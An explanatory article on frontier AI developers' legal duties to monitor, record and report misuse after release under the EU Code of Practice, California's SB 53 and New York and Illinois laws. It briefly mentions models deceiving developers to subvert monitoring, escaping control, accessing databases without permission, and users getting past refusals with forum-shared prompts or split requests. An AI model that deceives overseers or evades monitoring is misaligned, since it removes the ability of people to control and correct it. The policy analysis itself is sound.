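# Duties to monitor and report misuse of frontier AI models after release

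## What a duty to watch for misuse after release consists of

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and offer them to the public and to other businesses. The developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release. After release, a very large number of strangers use it, and a few will try to do harm with it.

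The European Union and three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws that give developers duties after a model's release. An EU code of practice details the European rules, and developers may follow it or show by other means that they comply. The major developers have also published safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. The worry behind these measures has become less speculative. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) points out that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission.

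### Misuse, accidents and models acting on their own

Misuse occurs when a person or group uses a model to cause harm, for example by getting its help to make a nerve agent. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, as when a model asked to tidy a firm's files deletes the wrong ones. Sometimes a model takes harmful actions that neither its user nor its developer told it to take, such as getting around the controls meant to confine it.

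Accidents, misuse and models acting on their own are discovered in different ways. The victim of an accident is often the customer, who will complain. A person who misuses a model has good reason to keep quiet, and may be the only one who knows. A model acting on its own leaves traces in the developer's logs, though those traces are harder to trust if the model is also deceiving the developer. Some cases are mixed. Someone who gives a malicious instruction to an AI agent (a model that carries out a chain of actions by itself) and then leaves it running has misused it, but most of the harm happens while nobody is supervising the agent.

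California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does not define misuse. The closest it comes is a line in the legislature's findings that names catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The operative part of the statute then drops the distinction. Developers report a single category, the "critical safety incident", which takes in four kinds of event:

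- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or tampering with them or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

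The statute covers misuse by users mainly through its definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Only the weapons item is plainly about misuse, and it excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

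The other states follow the same pattern. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* lists nearly identical kinds of event for New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois statute adopts substantially the same core requirements as its two predecessors. As a result, a regulator may not be able to tell from a count of incidents how many involved misuse. SB 53 requires four items in a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event arose from the developer's internal use of the model. It does not require a separate entry for who or what caused the harm.

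### What a developer can see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can in principle scan every prompt and output. It can also examine accounts, not just individual conversations. Twenty new accounts that share a payment card and send near-identical requests at four in the morning are suspicious even if no single request is. Victims, security researchers, other companies and the police also send the developer tips.

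*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists the EU Code's monitoring methods, which include privacy-preserving logging, tracking violations of usage restrictions, user feedback and dedicated reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and monitoring code repositories and social media. How much a developer can see depends on how users access the model. If the developer has published the weights for download, people run copies on their own machines, and the developer never receives those prompts and has to rely almost entirely on tips and public traces of misuse.

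Developers that see the traffic usually review it in stages. An automated classifier, often a smaller model, scans conversations and flags suspicious ones for a human reviewer to read. If the reviewer concludes that the user is misusing the model, the developer bans the account and, in serious cases, refers the matter to the police or warns the intended victim.

Human review is needed because harmful use is rare, so most of the conversations a classifier flags may be harmless. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches every malicious conversation but also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of 100,000 conversations, it will flag about 101, only one of which is malicious. Any rare event gives a similar ratio. False alarms can also closely resemble real misuse. For example, a penetration tester, whom a company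 pays to attack its own systems, asks a model much the same questions as a criminal would.

### Looking, keeping records, reporting, correcting

This work can be split into four acts. The developer looks for misuse, keeps records of what it finds, reports to an authority, and corrects whatever allowed the misuse to happen. A law may require any one of these without the others.

In a hypothetical case, someone with a paid account spends a week asking a model how to get into a regional water company's control system, then has it write a program to switch off the pumps.

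Watching for misuse includes whatever lets the developer notice it, such as a classifier that flags a conversation or a reviewer who reads it the next morning. A developer that doesn't watch finds out only when investigators trace a harmful program back to its model, or never finds out.

Keeping records means saving the conversations, the account details and a note of who decided what and when. The other parts of the duty depend on these records. If the developer deletes conversations after thirty days and the police call in week six, they can no longer examine those conversations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, developers that sign the EU Code commit to keeping incident reports for at least five years and records of their safety and risk management for at least ten.

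Reporting means telling a public authority because the law requires it, unlike the referral described above, which is voluntary for the developer. Whether a reporting duty arises in the water case depends on how far the user got. If the developer bans the account before any attack takes place, the event is a near miss, meaning it could have caused reportable harm but did not. California's category would not cover it, since three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer.

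Suppose instead that the attack works, the pumps stop for a day, and the water company loses $4 million. A developer that had signed the EU Code could have two days to report it, which is the deadline artificialintelligenceact.eu gives for incidents affecting critical infrastructure. In California, the same developer would very probably not have to report it. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and here a person directed the attack throughout. The loss is also far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

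A developer can respond to misuse narrowly, by banning the user's account, or more broadly, by retraining the classifier or refusing a whole class of requests about industrial control systems to stop others from doing the same. The EU Code goes as far as taking the model off the market if the risk has become unacceptable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it doesn't prescribe any particular correction.

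The acts also differ in what triggers them. A monitoring duty requires the developer to look for problems whether or not any have come to light. The EU's version is called post-market monitoring, which means gathering information on a product's risks once it is on sale. A knowledge-triggered duty begins only when the developer learns of an incident. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. Under the RAISE Act, as Bloomberg Government describes it, the limit for most incidents is 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred.

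California's legislature treated monitoring and reporting as the same thing when it found that incident reporting systems "enable monitoring" of AI's effects after deployment. That is true for the state, which cannot see model traffic and learns from the reports. But the finding does not address how developers learn of anything worth reporting.

### Which companies the duties cover

Whether the laws cover a developer depends mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, so the law can apply before the company has anything to release.

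The EU threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its "systemic risk" class once its training compute passes 10^25 operations.

The states also classify developers by size. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that every frontier developer in New York must report critical safety incidents and meet some transparency duties, regardless of revenue, and that large ones have additional duties. SB 53 splits its duties in the same way, so a company with modest sales and a very large model must report incidents in California but need not publish a framework. New York's act covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state,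 and it exempts academic institutions. The text of SB 53 contains neither limit.

Very few companies meet these tests. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number under SB 53 at "approximately five to eight", including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This figure is rough because not all developers publish their training compute. The EU rules must cover at least as many companies, and very likely more, because they set a lower threshold and have no revenue test.

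The law's coverage may also change. Singer and colleagues list which companies to cover among the design questions California still faces, and SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Only the legislature can change them. For now, the reporting duty does not cover misuse of models below the threshold, though California encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that such models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

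### When the duties begin

The instruments have been introduced in stages, and several of the dates are still in the future as of early December 2026. The legislative history for New York comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the main dates for Illinois come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| Date | What happens | Source |
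|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin for newly released general-purpose models | artificialintelligenceact.eu |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | AGORA |
| 19 December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53's duties take effect | |
| 27 March 2026 | New York's governor signs the amended RAISE Act | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
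| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Latham & Watkins |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains its powers to enforce the EU duties | artificialintelligenceact.eu |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect, and so does the Illinois act in part | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*; Latham & Watkins |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply with the EU duties | artificialintelligenceact.eu |
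| 1 January 2028 | The remaining Illinois duties begin, outside audits among them | Latham & Watkins |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, developers had duties in the EU that the European Commission could not yet enforce by demanding information, requiring access to a model or ordering a recall.

It is unclear when incident reporting becomes mandatory in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine appears to include it among the duties that start in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which predates the signing, lists only transparency reporting and audits as starting that year, so incident reporting would start in 2027.

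Congress could still change the American half of the table. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers developers training models above the same 10^26 threshold. Its original version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released an outline on 19 November of a version that would leave more protective state laws in force. The full text of that version had not been published by the end of November.

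## The EU Code of Practice: the duty to monitor models on the market

Article 55 of the AI Act is the binding EU rule for models with systemic risk. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers must test these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses and ways to misuse them. They must also assess and reduce the risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from cyberattacks. The summary does not list monitoring after release as a separate duty.

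The EU's Code of Practice makes post-market monitoring part of the analysis of systemic risk, citing Article 55(1) of the AI Act as the legal basis. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that the Act requires models to be monitored once they are on the market, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

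Independent experts drafted the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. The monitoring rules are in its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Following the Code is voluntary, and the chapter states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could therefore find that a developer had followed the Code but still broken Article 55.

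### Who signed, and what the others must show

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Many of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably have no model capable enough to fall under the safety chapter. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

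Meta refused to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are also missing from the European Commission's list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55, and according to the Commission's *General FAQ* they have to "demonstrate compliance through other means". They also lose legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

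It is less clear what would count as other means. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, offers one indication in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He infers from the requests, which the AI Office sent in August 2026, that it expects developers either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters by another route. If he is right, Meta would have to show that its monitoring achieves what the Code's monitoring would achieve, and the Code's wording would matter almost as much to Meta as it does to OpenAI.

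### What Measure 3.5 requires

Measure 3.5 of the chapter requires a developer to carry out "appropriate post-market monitoring" from the day it puts a model on the market until the day it retires the model. The main purpose is to find out whether the model's risks are still acceptable.

Before release, the developer writes down how much risk it will accept, using measurable tiers of capability for the main risks. A hypothetical tier might cover models that can guide a biology graduate through growing a dangerous virus. The developer then releases the model because it believes the model falls short of that tier, or that safeguards will keep people from using the ability. Either belief can prove wrong once millions of people have access, and monitoring is supposed to provide evidence of whether it has.

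The developer should also use monitoring to decide when to update its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable. It must use "best efforts" to gather information for forecasting when it will have a model in the next risk tier.

Measure 3.5 concerns systemic risks only, and the word "misuse" doesn't appear in it. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider:

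- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation usually involve a person with bad intentions, so monitoring for them is largely monitoring for misuse. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples they must draw on include child sexual abuse material. But the duty probably wouldn't cover a user who gets a model to write letters that swindle pensioners one at a time, unless the developer had identified fraud as a systemic risk of its model.

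The developer must gather information about the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Propensities are what the model tends to do, and affordances are the tools and access it has. Misuse would show up mainly in the effects. Read literally, the "and/or" would allow a developer to gather information only about capabilities, for instance by rerunning its tests on the released model, without learning what people do with it.

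A developer's firmest obligation is to monitor its model inside any system it offers itself, such as ChatGPT in OpenAI's case. The Code requires monitoring to "include" the model in these systems, and its glossary treats "including", in all its grammatical forms, as introducing the minimum required.

The methods are much looser. The Code lists eleven, and the developer must "take into account" the list, but the Code presents them as examples and joins them with "and/or". A developer has to consider them, and may then use some of them or something else entirely. They differ a good deal in where the information comes from:

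| Source of the information | Methods on the Code's list |
|---|---|
| Other people bring it to the developer | User feedback; reporting channels, which may be anonymous; incident forms; bug bounties; community-run evaluations and leaderboards; talks with affected groups; support for outside research |
| The developer searches public places | Software repositories, known malware, forums and social media |
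| The developer draws largely on its own data | Privacy-preserving logs and metadata; information about breaches of use restrictions; features hidden from outsiders, such as a model's unpublished reasoning |

Seven of the eleven methods rely on somebody coming forward or doing their own research. These seven work better for accidents and flaws than for misuse, which the user has good reason to hide.

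By searching public sources, a developer can catch misuse that has left traces outside the conversation. A criminal forum may offer a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, and the developer can test the prompt. If a security firm publishes a malware sample, the developer can look for signs that its model wrote some of the code.

The method closest to misuse monitoring is collecting information about breaches of use restrictions (the developer's rules on what users may do) and about incidents that result from those breaches. The Code does not specify how the developer learns of a breach, so a victim's complaint would count as well as a classifier's flag.

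Only one method, "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis", expressly mentions the model's inputs and outputs. The Code's examples are watermarks, metadata and other provenance techniques, which help to trace where a piece of text or an image came from rather than scan conversations for dangerous requests. Measure 5.1 gives "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" as an example of a safeguard, but scanning is optional there too.

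### From a finding to a withdrawal

Suppose a developer's staff find a prompt, posted on a forum, that makes their model help with attacks on industrial control systems. They try the prompt, and it works. They search their logs and find that forty accounts have used it, though no attack seems to have followed.

Measure 1.2 requires the developer to assess risk continuously, drawing on monitoring, quick automated tests and information about serious incidents. Depending on the results, the developer has to broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out the full assessment again. It must also take the results into account in its safeguards. In this case it would presumably block the prompt and train the model to refuse similar requests.

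The developer must then decide whether the finding requires an update to its Model Report. Measure 7.6 requires one if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code lists near misses, which fall outside California's incident category, among its examples of such grounds, so the forty accounts could require an update even though nobody came to harm.

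This is more demanding than it looks because the developer itself sets some of the triggers for an update, and the regulator sees them. The original Model Report must describe the conditions under which the developer's case would no longer hold, and the Code gives the occurrence of any such condition as an example of grounds for an update. If the developer wrote that safety depended on the model refusing this kind of request, a widely shared prompt that defeats the refusals would very likely qualify.

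The Code gives the developer "a reasonable amount of time", with no fixed deadline, to make an update triggered by a discovery like this one. The developer must give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of approving it. For its most capable models on the market, the developer must also provide an updated report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, for example because a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

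A near miss can also lead to a review of the developer's whole safety framework. Measure 1.3 requires a review at least every twelve months, and sooner if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is, or soon will be, materially inadequate. Incidents and near misses involving similar models, including other companies' models, count towards those grounds, so a developer that learns of a successful attack with a rival's model may have to review its own framework early.

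If the new assessment finds that the risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and assess the risk again before proceeding. In the case of the forty accounts, repairing the refusals would probably be enough. If no repair worked, the developer might have to limit the model to vetted users or take it off the market.

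Most of this depends on how closely the developer monitors its models. Its "reasonable grounds" for an update usually come from its own monitoring, so a developer that monitors little will seldom find a reason to update anything. The regular reviews help because they are due whether or not anything has been found, but a developer with poor monitoring will have little evidence of misuse to include in them.

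### Access for outside evaluators

Measure 3.5 also requires the developer to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to its model. An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. An earlier draft of the Code also combined monitoring after release with access for outside evaluators, and the access was controversial.

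Evaluators should get the most capable version on the market and, where available, its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, so they can find out how a user could misuse the model after getting past the public version's safeguards.

The developer selects the evaluators, but must publish its criteria for judging their applications. It can provide access over the internet, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. It may not train its models on the evaluators' prompts or the resulting outputs without their express permission.

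There is an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use it, the developer must meet three conditions:

- it foresees no materially different way for the risk to come about than with the reference model;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk;
- it knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would point to a material increase in risk.

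A reference model can be one that was already on the market when the Code came out. Around then, the chairs who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the most advanced models on the EU market, in a statement that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces. OpenAI might therefore be able to use o3 as the reference for a later, cheaper model of about the same ability. Another developer would find this harder because it would need access to everything required for a full risk assessment of o3, including its weights.

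A model that has been through the Code's full assessment can also become a reference once the AI Office has its Model Report, if there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception therefore directs outside testing towards models that go beyond what a developer has already assessed. This is a sensible use of scarce evaluators, but a cheap and popular model can attract more misuse without being more capable. The developer would have to notice this under the last of the three conditions, since the Code lists a model's number of users as a possible source of risk. The exception removes only the duty to provide access under Measure 3.5, so the developer must still monitor the model.

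Evaluators also need protection, because testing a model for misuse looks much like misusing it. A developer could respond by closing the tester's account or suing. The Code forbids legal and technical retaliation against evaluators who meet its conditions. They must not deliberately disrupt the service, unlawfully use confidential user data, put public safety at significant risk or use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

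The protection covers "the independent external evaluators", so a hobbyist who breaks a model's safeguards from an ordinary account may not be able to rely on it. Measure 3.5 also gives evaluators no right to see the developer's records of its users, such as conversations, account histories or lists of banned users. Their access lets them test whether a model would help with a cyberattack, but not find out whether anyone has asked it to.

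### How much monitoring is "appropriate"

Measure 3.5 does not specify how much of a model's traffic a developer should examine, how often, or how long it should keep the logs. The standard is "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative method.

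The glossary then defines best practice as whatever developers of such models accept as working best at the time, so the standard depends partly on what the industry does. If every large developer scans conversations for signs of weapons work, one that doesn't will have to explain why. But the standard could weaken if they all cut back on monitoring.

Other parts of the Code limit this drift. Its recitals state that appropriate measures will often require at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They also make scrutiny proportionate to the risk, so a model that can help design a weapon needs closer monitoring than one that can't. Finally, they require readers to interpret the measures in light of their purpose.

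The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) suggests how lawyers might apply such wording, although it concerns a different commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It considers the text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, along with proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that an interpretation should give a rule practical effect. On this approach, monitoring that has almost no chance of detecting the risk in question would be unlikely to satisfy Measure 3.5.

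### Could a developer comply without looking at user traffic?

A hypothetical developer runs a chatbot on its own servers and never examines conversations, even with software. It has a feedback button and a bug bounty, its staff read hacker forums, and it reruns its capability tests every few months. It has considered all eleven methods and written down why it chose these.

The developer can reasonably argue that it complies. No method on the list is compulsory, and the developer is gathering information about the model's capabilities. It can claim that it monitors the model inside its own product through the feedback button. It can also point out that the Code's only method for examining inputs and outputs preserves privacy, which suggests that the drafters did not want conversations to be read indiscriminately.

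The argument is strongest for a model too weak to give meaningful help with any systemic risk. Reading people's conversations with it would add little, and the Code's principle of proportionality supports not reading them. The argument also holds for copies that others run from published weights, since the developer never receives those conversations.

The argument is much weaker for a hosted model with dangerous abilities. Someone using a chatbot to plan a nerve agent attack won't press the feedback button, and may post nothing on a public forum until it is too late. The developer's own safety case would probably weaken the argument further. If the developer claims in its Model Report that the risk is acceptable because the model refuses dangerous requests, it needs to know whether users are getting past the refusals, and tests before release can't show what users have worked out since.

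So the text permits a developer to ignore user traffic, but its purpose makes that hard to defend for the models that matter most. Even then, the Code does not require people to read conversations. A developer could have a classifier do most of the monitoring or examine only a sample, and the Code sets no minimum sample size.

A developer's obligation to monitor its own products covers its chatbot, but not another company's product that uses the same model. The general duty still applies to the model, but the developer could argue that lighter monitoring is appropriate where a business customer deals with the users.

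The developer makes these judgements first, and the AI Office can check them later. Under Measure 10.1, the developer must keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and provide them if the AI Office asks. The AI Office would still depend on the developer's account of its own monitoring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups make a similar complaint, that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

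The AI Office made its first formal requests for information in August 2026, and they covered the monitoring of models on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had replied and that the Commission was analysing their answers, as Diário de Notícias reported in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Those answers should help the AI Office compare developers' practices and so decide what "appropriate" means.

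The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, after a series of incidents involving their AI agents. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, monitoring that was appropriate for one model might not be appropriate for the next, because the same methods could reveal less.

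## The EU duty to track and report serious incidents

Some misuse will cause harm however closely developers monitor their models. Under Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, anyone who develops a systemic-risk model must log serious incidents as they come to light and report them "without undue delay", together with any steps that might put things right, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Developers must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Like the rest of Article 55, this duty applies to Meta, which did not sign the Code, as much as to the companies that did.

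As recently as July 2025, only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

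- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough, so the bar is far lower than California's.

The definition of a serious incident covers AI systems, but Article 55 binds the developers of models. A system is a product built around a model, such as ChatGPT or a bank's customer service assistant. If the bank's assistant harms somebody, the incident occurred in the bank's system, and it isn't clear that the model's developer has to report it.

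The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, notes that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems. It refers developers of general-purpose models to Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice and to other Commission guidelines on how the term applies to them. The test under Commitment 9 is the "involvement of their model" in the harm, so a signatory must report an incident its model led to, even if another company built the system.

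### When a person chooses the harm

In misuse cases, a person uses the model to help them do harm. Without the words "directly or indirectly", a developer could argue that only that person caused the harm.

Under the draft guidance, an incident is a cause of harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. If an attacker who can't program gets a model to write the software that shuts down a water company's pumps, the model's help clearly passes this test. If the attacker already had the software and used the model only to correct the spelling in a ransom note, the help probably doesn't pass. The case is harder if the attacker could have written the software alone, but more slowly. The words "in its concrete form" suggest that the model's help would still count, since without it the attack would have come later or taken a different shape.

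Several of the draft's examples involve a person who acts on a system's output, such as a doctor who relies on a wrong analysis of a scan, but none involves a person who means to do harm. The draft treats a system as the cause of an incident only when people use it for its intended purpose or in a "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and it excludes incidents due to users' wrong and unexpected use. A frontier developer would struggle to argue that the use of its model in a large cyberattack was unexpected, because the Code requires developers to assess that risk before release.

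The word "incident" is harder to apply to misuse. The Act does not define it, and the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A model that writes attack software on request may be working exactly as built, so this misuse might not count as an incident.

The draft offers two ways around this. First, it treats any failure to perform as the technical documentation states as a malfunction, including under foreseeable misuse, so a model could count as malfunctioning if a prompt defeats its documented refusals. Second, it cites the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, under which harm resulting from the "use" of an AI system is enough. The draft states that the EU aims to align its incident monitoring with that organisation's framework wherever possible.

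All of this applies to general-purpose models only by analogy. For signatories, the Code largely settles whether misuse counts as a serious incident. It sets a deadline for reporting cyberattacks and requires developers to describe any "circumventions" of their safeguards, which suggests that misuse does count. Meta, which has not signed the Code, has more room to argue otherwise.

### How developers must look for incidents

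Samwald and colleagues' draft of Measure 9.1 requires developers to consider the example methods in Measure 3.5 for tracking serious incidents and to review other sources, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. This review requirement is stricter than Measure 3.5, which makes searching public sources optional.

The developer must also help others report incidents by telling users, companies that build on the model and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting to it or to the authorities. The developer's own channel matters because the AI Office's tools serve other purposes. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the AI Office's complaints tool does not cover the obligations for general-purpose models. Employees and contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower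 tool, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, but an ordinary victim of misuse can use neither route.

Like Measure 3.5, Measure 9.1 doesn't require the developer to search its own traffic. If a poisoner got instructions from a chatbot and told nobody, press reports of the death would give the developer no reason to check its traffic.

Commitment 9 also requires developers to give this work resources in proportion to the severity of the incident and the model's part in it.

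### What a report contains and when it is due

Measure 9.2 lists nine items. The initial report must cover seven of them:

- the start and end dates of the incident;
- the harm and its victims;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the material available that shows the model's involvement;
- what the developer has done or intends to do in response;
- anything it recommends that the authorities do.

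The developer can submit the other two later. One is a root cause analysis, which must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or the user got around. The other is any pattern in the developer's monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident.

The developer provides this information to the best of its knowledge and records what it doesn't yet know. The level of detail depends on the incident's severity. Once the AI Office has the root cause analysis, it should be able to tell misuse from an accident, which California may not be able to do from the much shorter reports it receives.

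The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

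A developer has twice as long to report a death as to report a cyberattack, probably because the damage from a cyberattack can spread faster. An attacker may use the same method on another target the next day.

Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches. Many breaches will cause one of the harms it does list, but someone could steal a model's weights without immediately hurting anyone or damaging anything. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, so a developer could argue that such a theft isn't a serious incident. The five-day deadline would make little sense on that reading, because it expressly covers stolen weights.

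The reporting period starts when the developer becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident", not when it hears of an attack. The developer must report the incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, even without proof. For example, if pumps stop during a cyberattack and the developer knows that its model wrote the attack software, it can't wait for a forensic report on whether the software stopped them.

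Measure 9.3 is less clear about when the deadline starts for a developer that suspects its model was involved but hasn't confirmed it. A cautious developer would count from the day it had good reason to suspect this. The deadlines run in calendar days, whereas other parts of the Code specify business days. Only "exceptional circumstances" excuse a late report.

The developer must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for these measures. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting periods, the developer can report them together but must meet the deadlines for the first.

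### An example with dates

Suppose that on Saturday 27 February 2027 somebody attacks a regional water company with software that a signatory's chatbot wrote. On Monday 1 March, the developer's staff read a news article in which an investigator says he suspects that an AI model wrote the software but doesn't know which one. The developer now has a reason to check its records, but it isn't yet aware that its model was involved.

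On Wednesday 3 March the police send the developer a copy of the software. Staff search the stored conversations and find the account used to request it, so the time limit for reporting runs from that day. The pumps are still off, and the water company's engineers can't say whether the attack has wrecked them.

The initial report is due on Friday 5 March if the disruption is irreversible, or Monday 8 March if the event is only a serious cybersecurity breach. The draft guidance for high-risk systems recommends an initial report when a company can't yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible. A careful model developer would do the same, reporting on 5 March that it has banned the account and doesn't yet know how the user got past the model's refusals.

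The following week, the engineers get the pumps running again. Under the draft, a disruption is irreversible if, for example, the company has to rebuild physical infrastructure or replace specialised equipment that isn't readily available. A shutdown that leaves the pumps intact would probably not qualify, so the two-day deadline probably did not apply. The attack is still reportable as a cybersecurity breach.

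The developer sends intermediate reports on 2 April and 30 April. Meanwhile, it discovers that the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces across several conversations. By 14 May it has retrained its classifier to compare conversations from the same account and has reassessed the risk. If those steps resolve the incident, the final report is due by 13 July.

Under Measure 9.4, the minimum five-year retention period starts on the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. The developer would keep a final report dated 13 July 2027 until at least July 2032.

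### Why tracking starts before the incident

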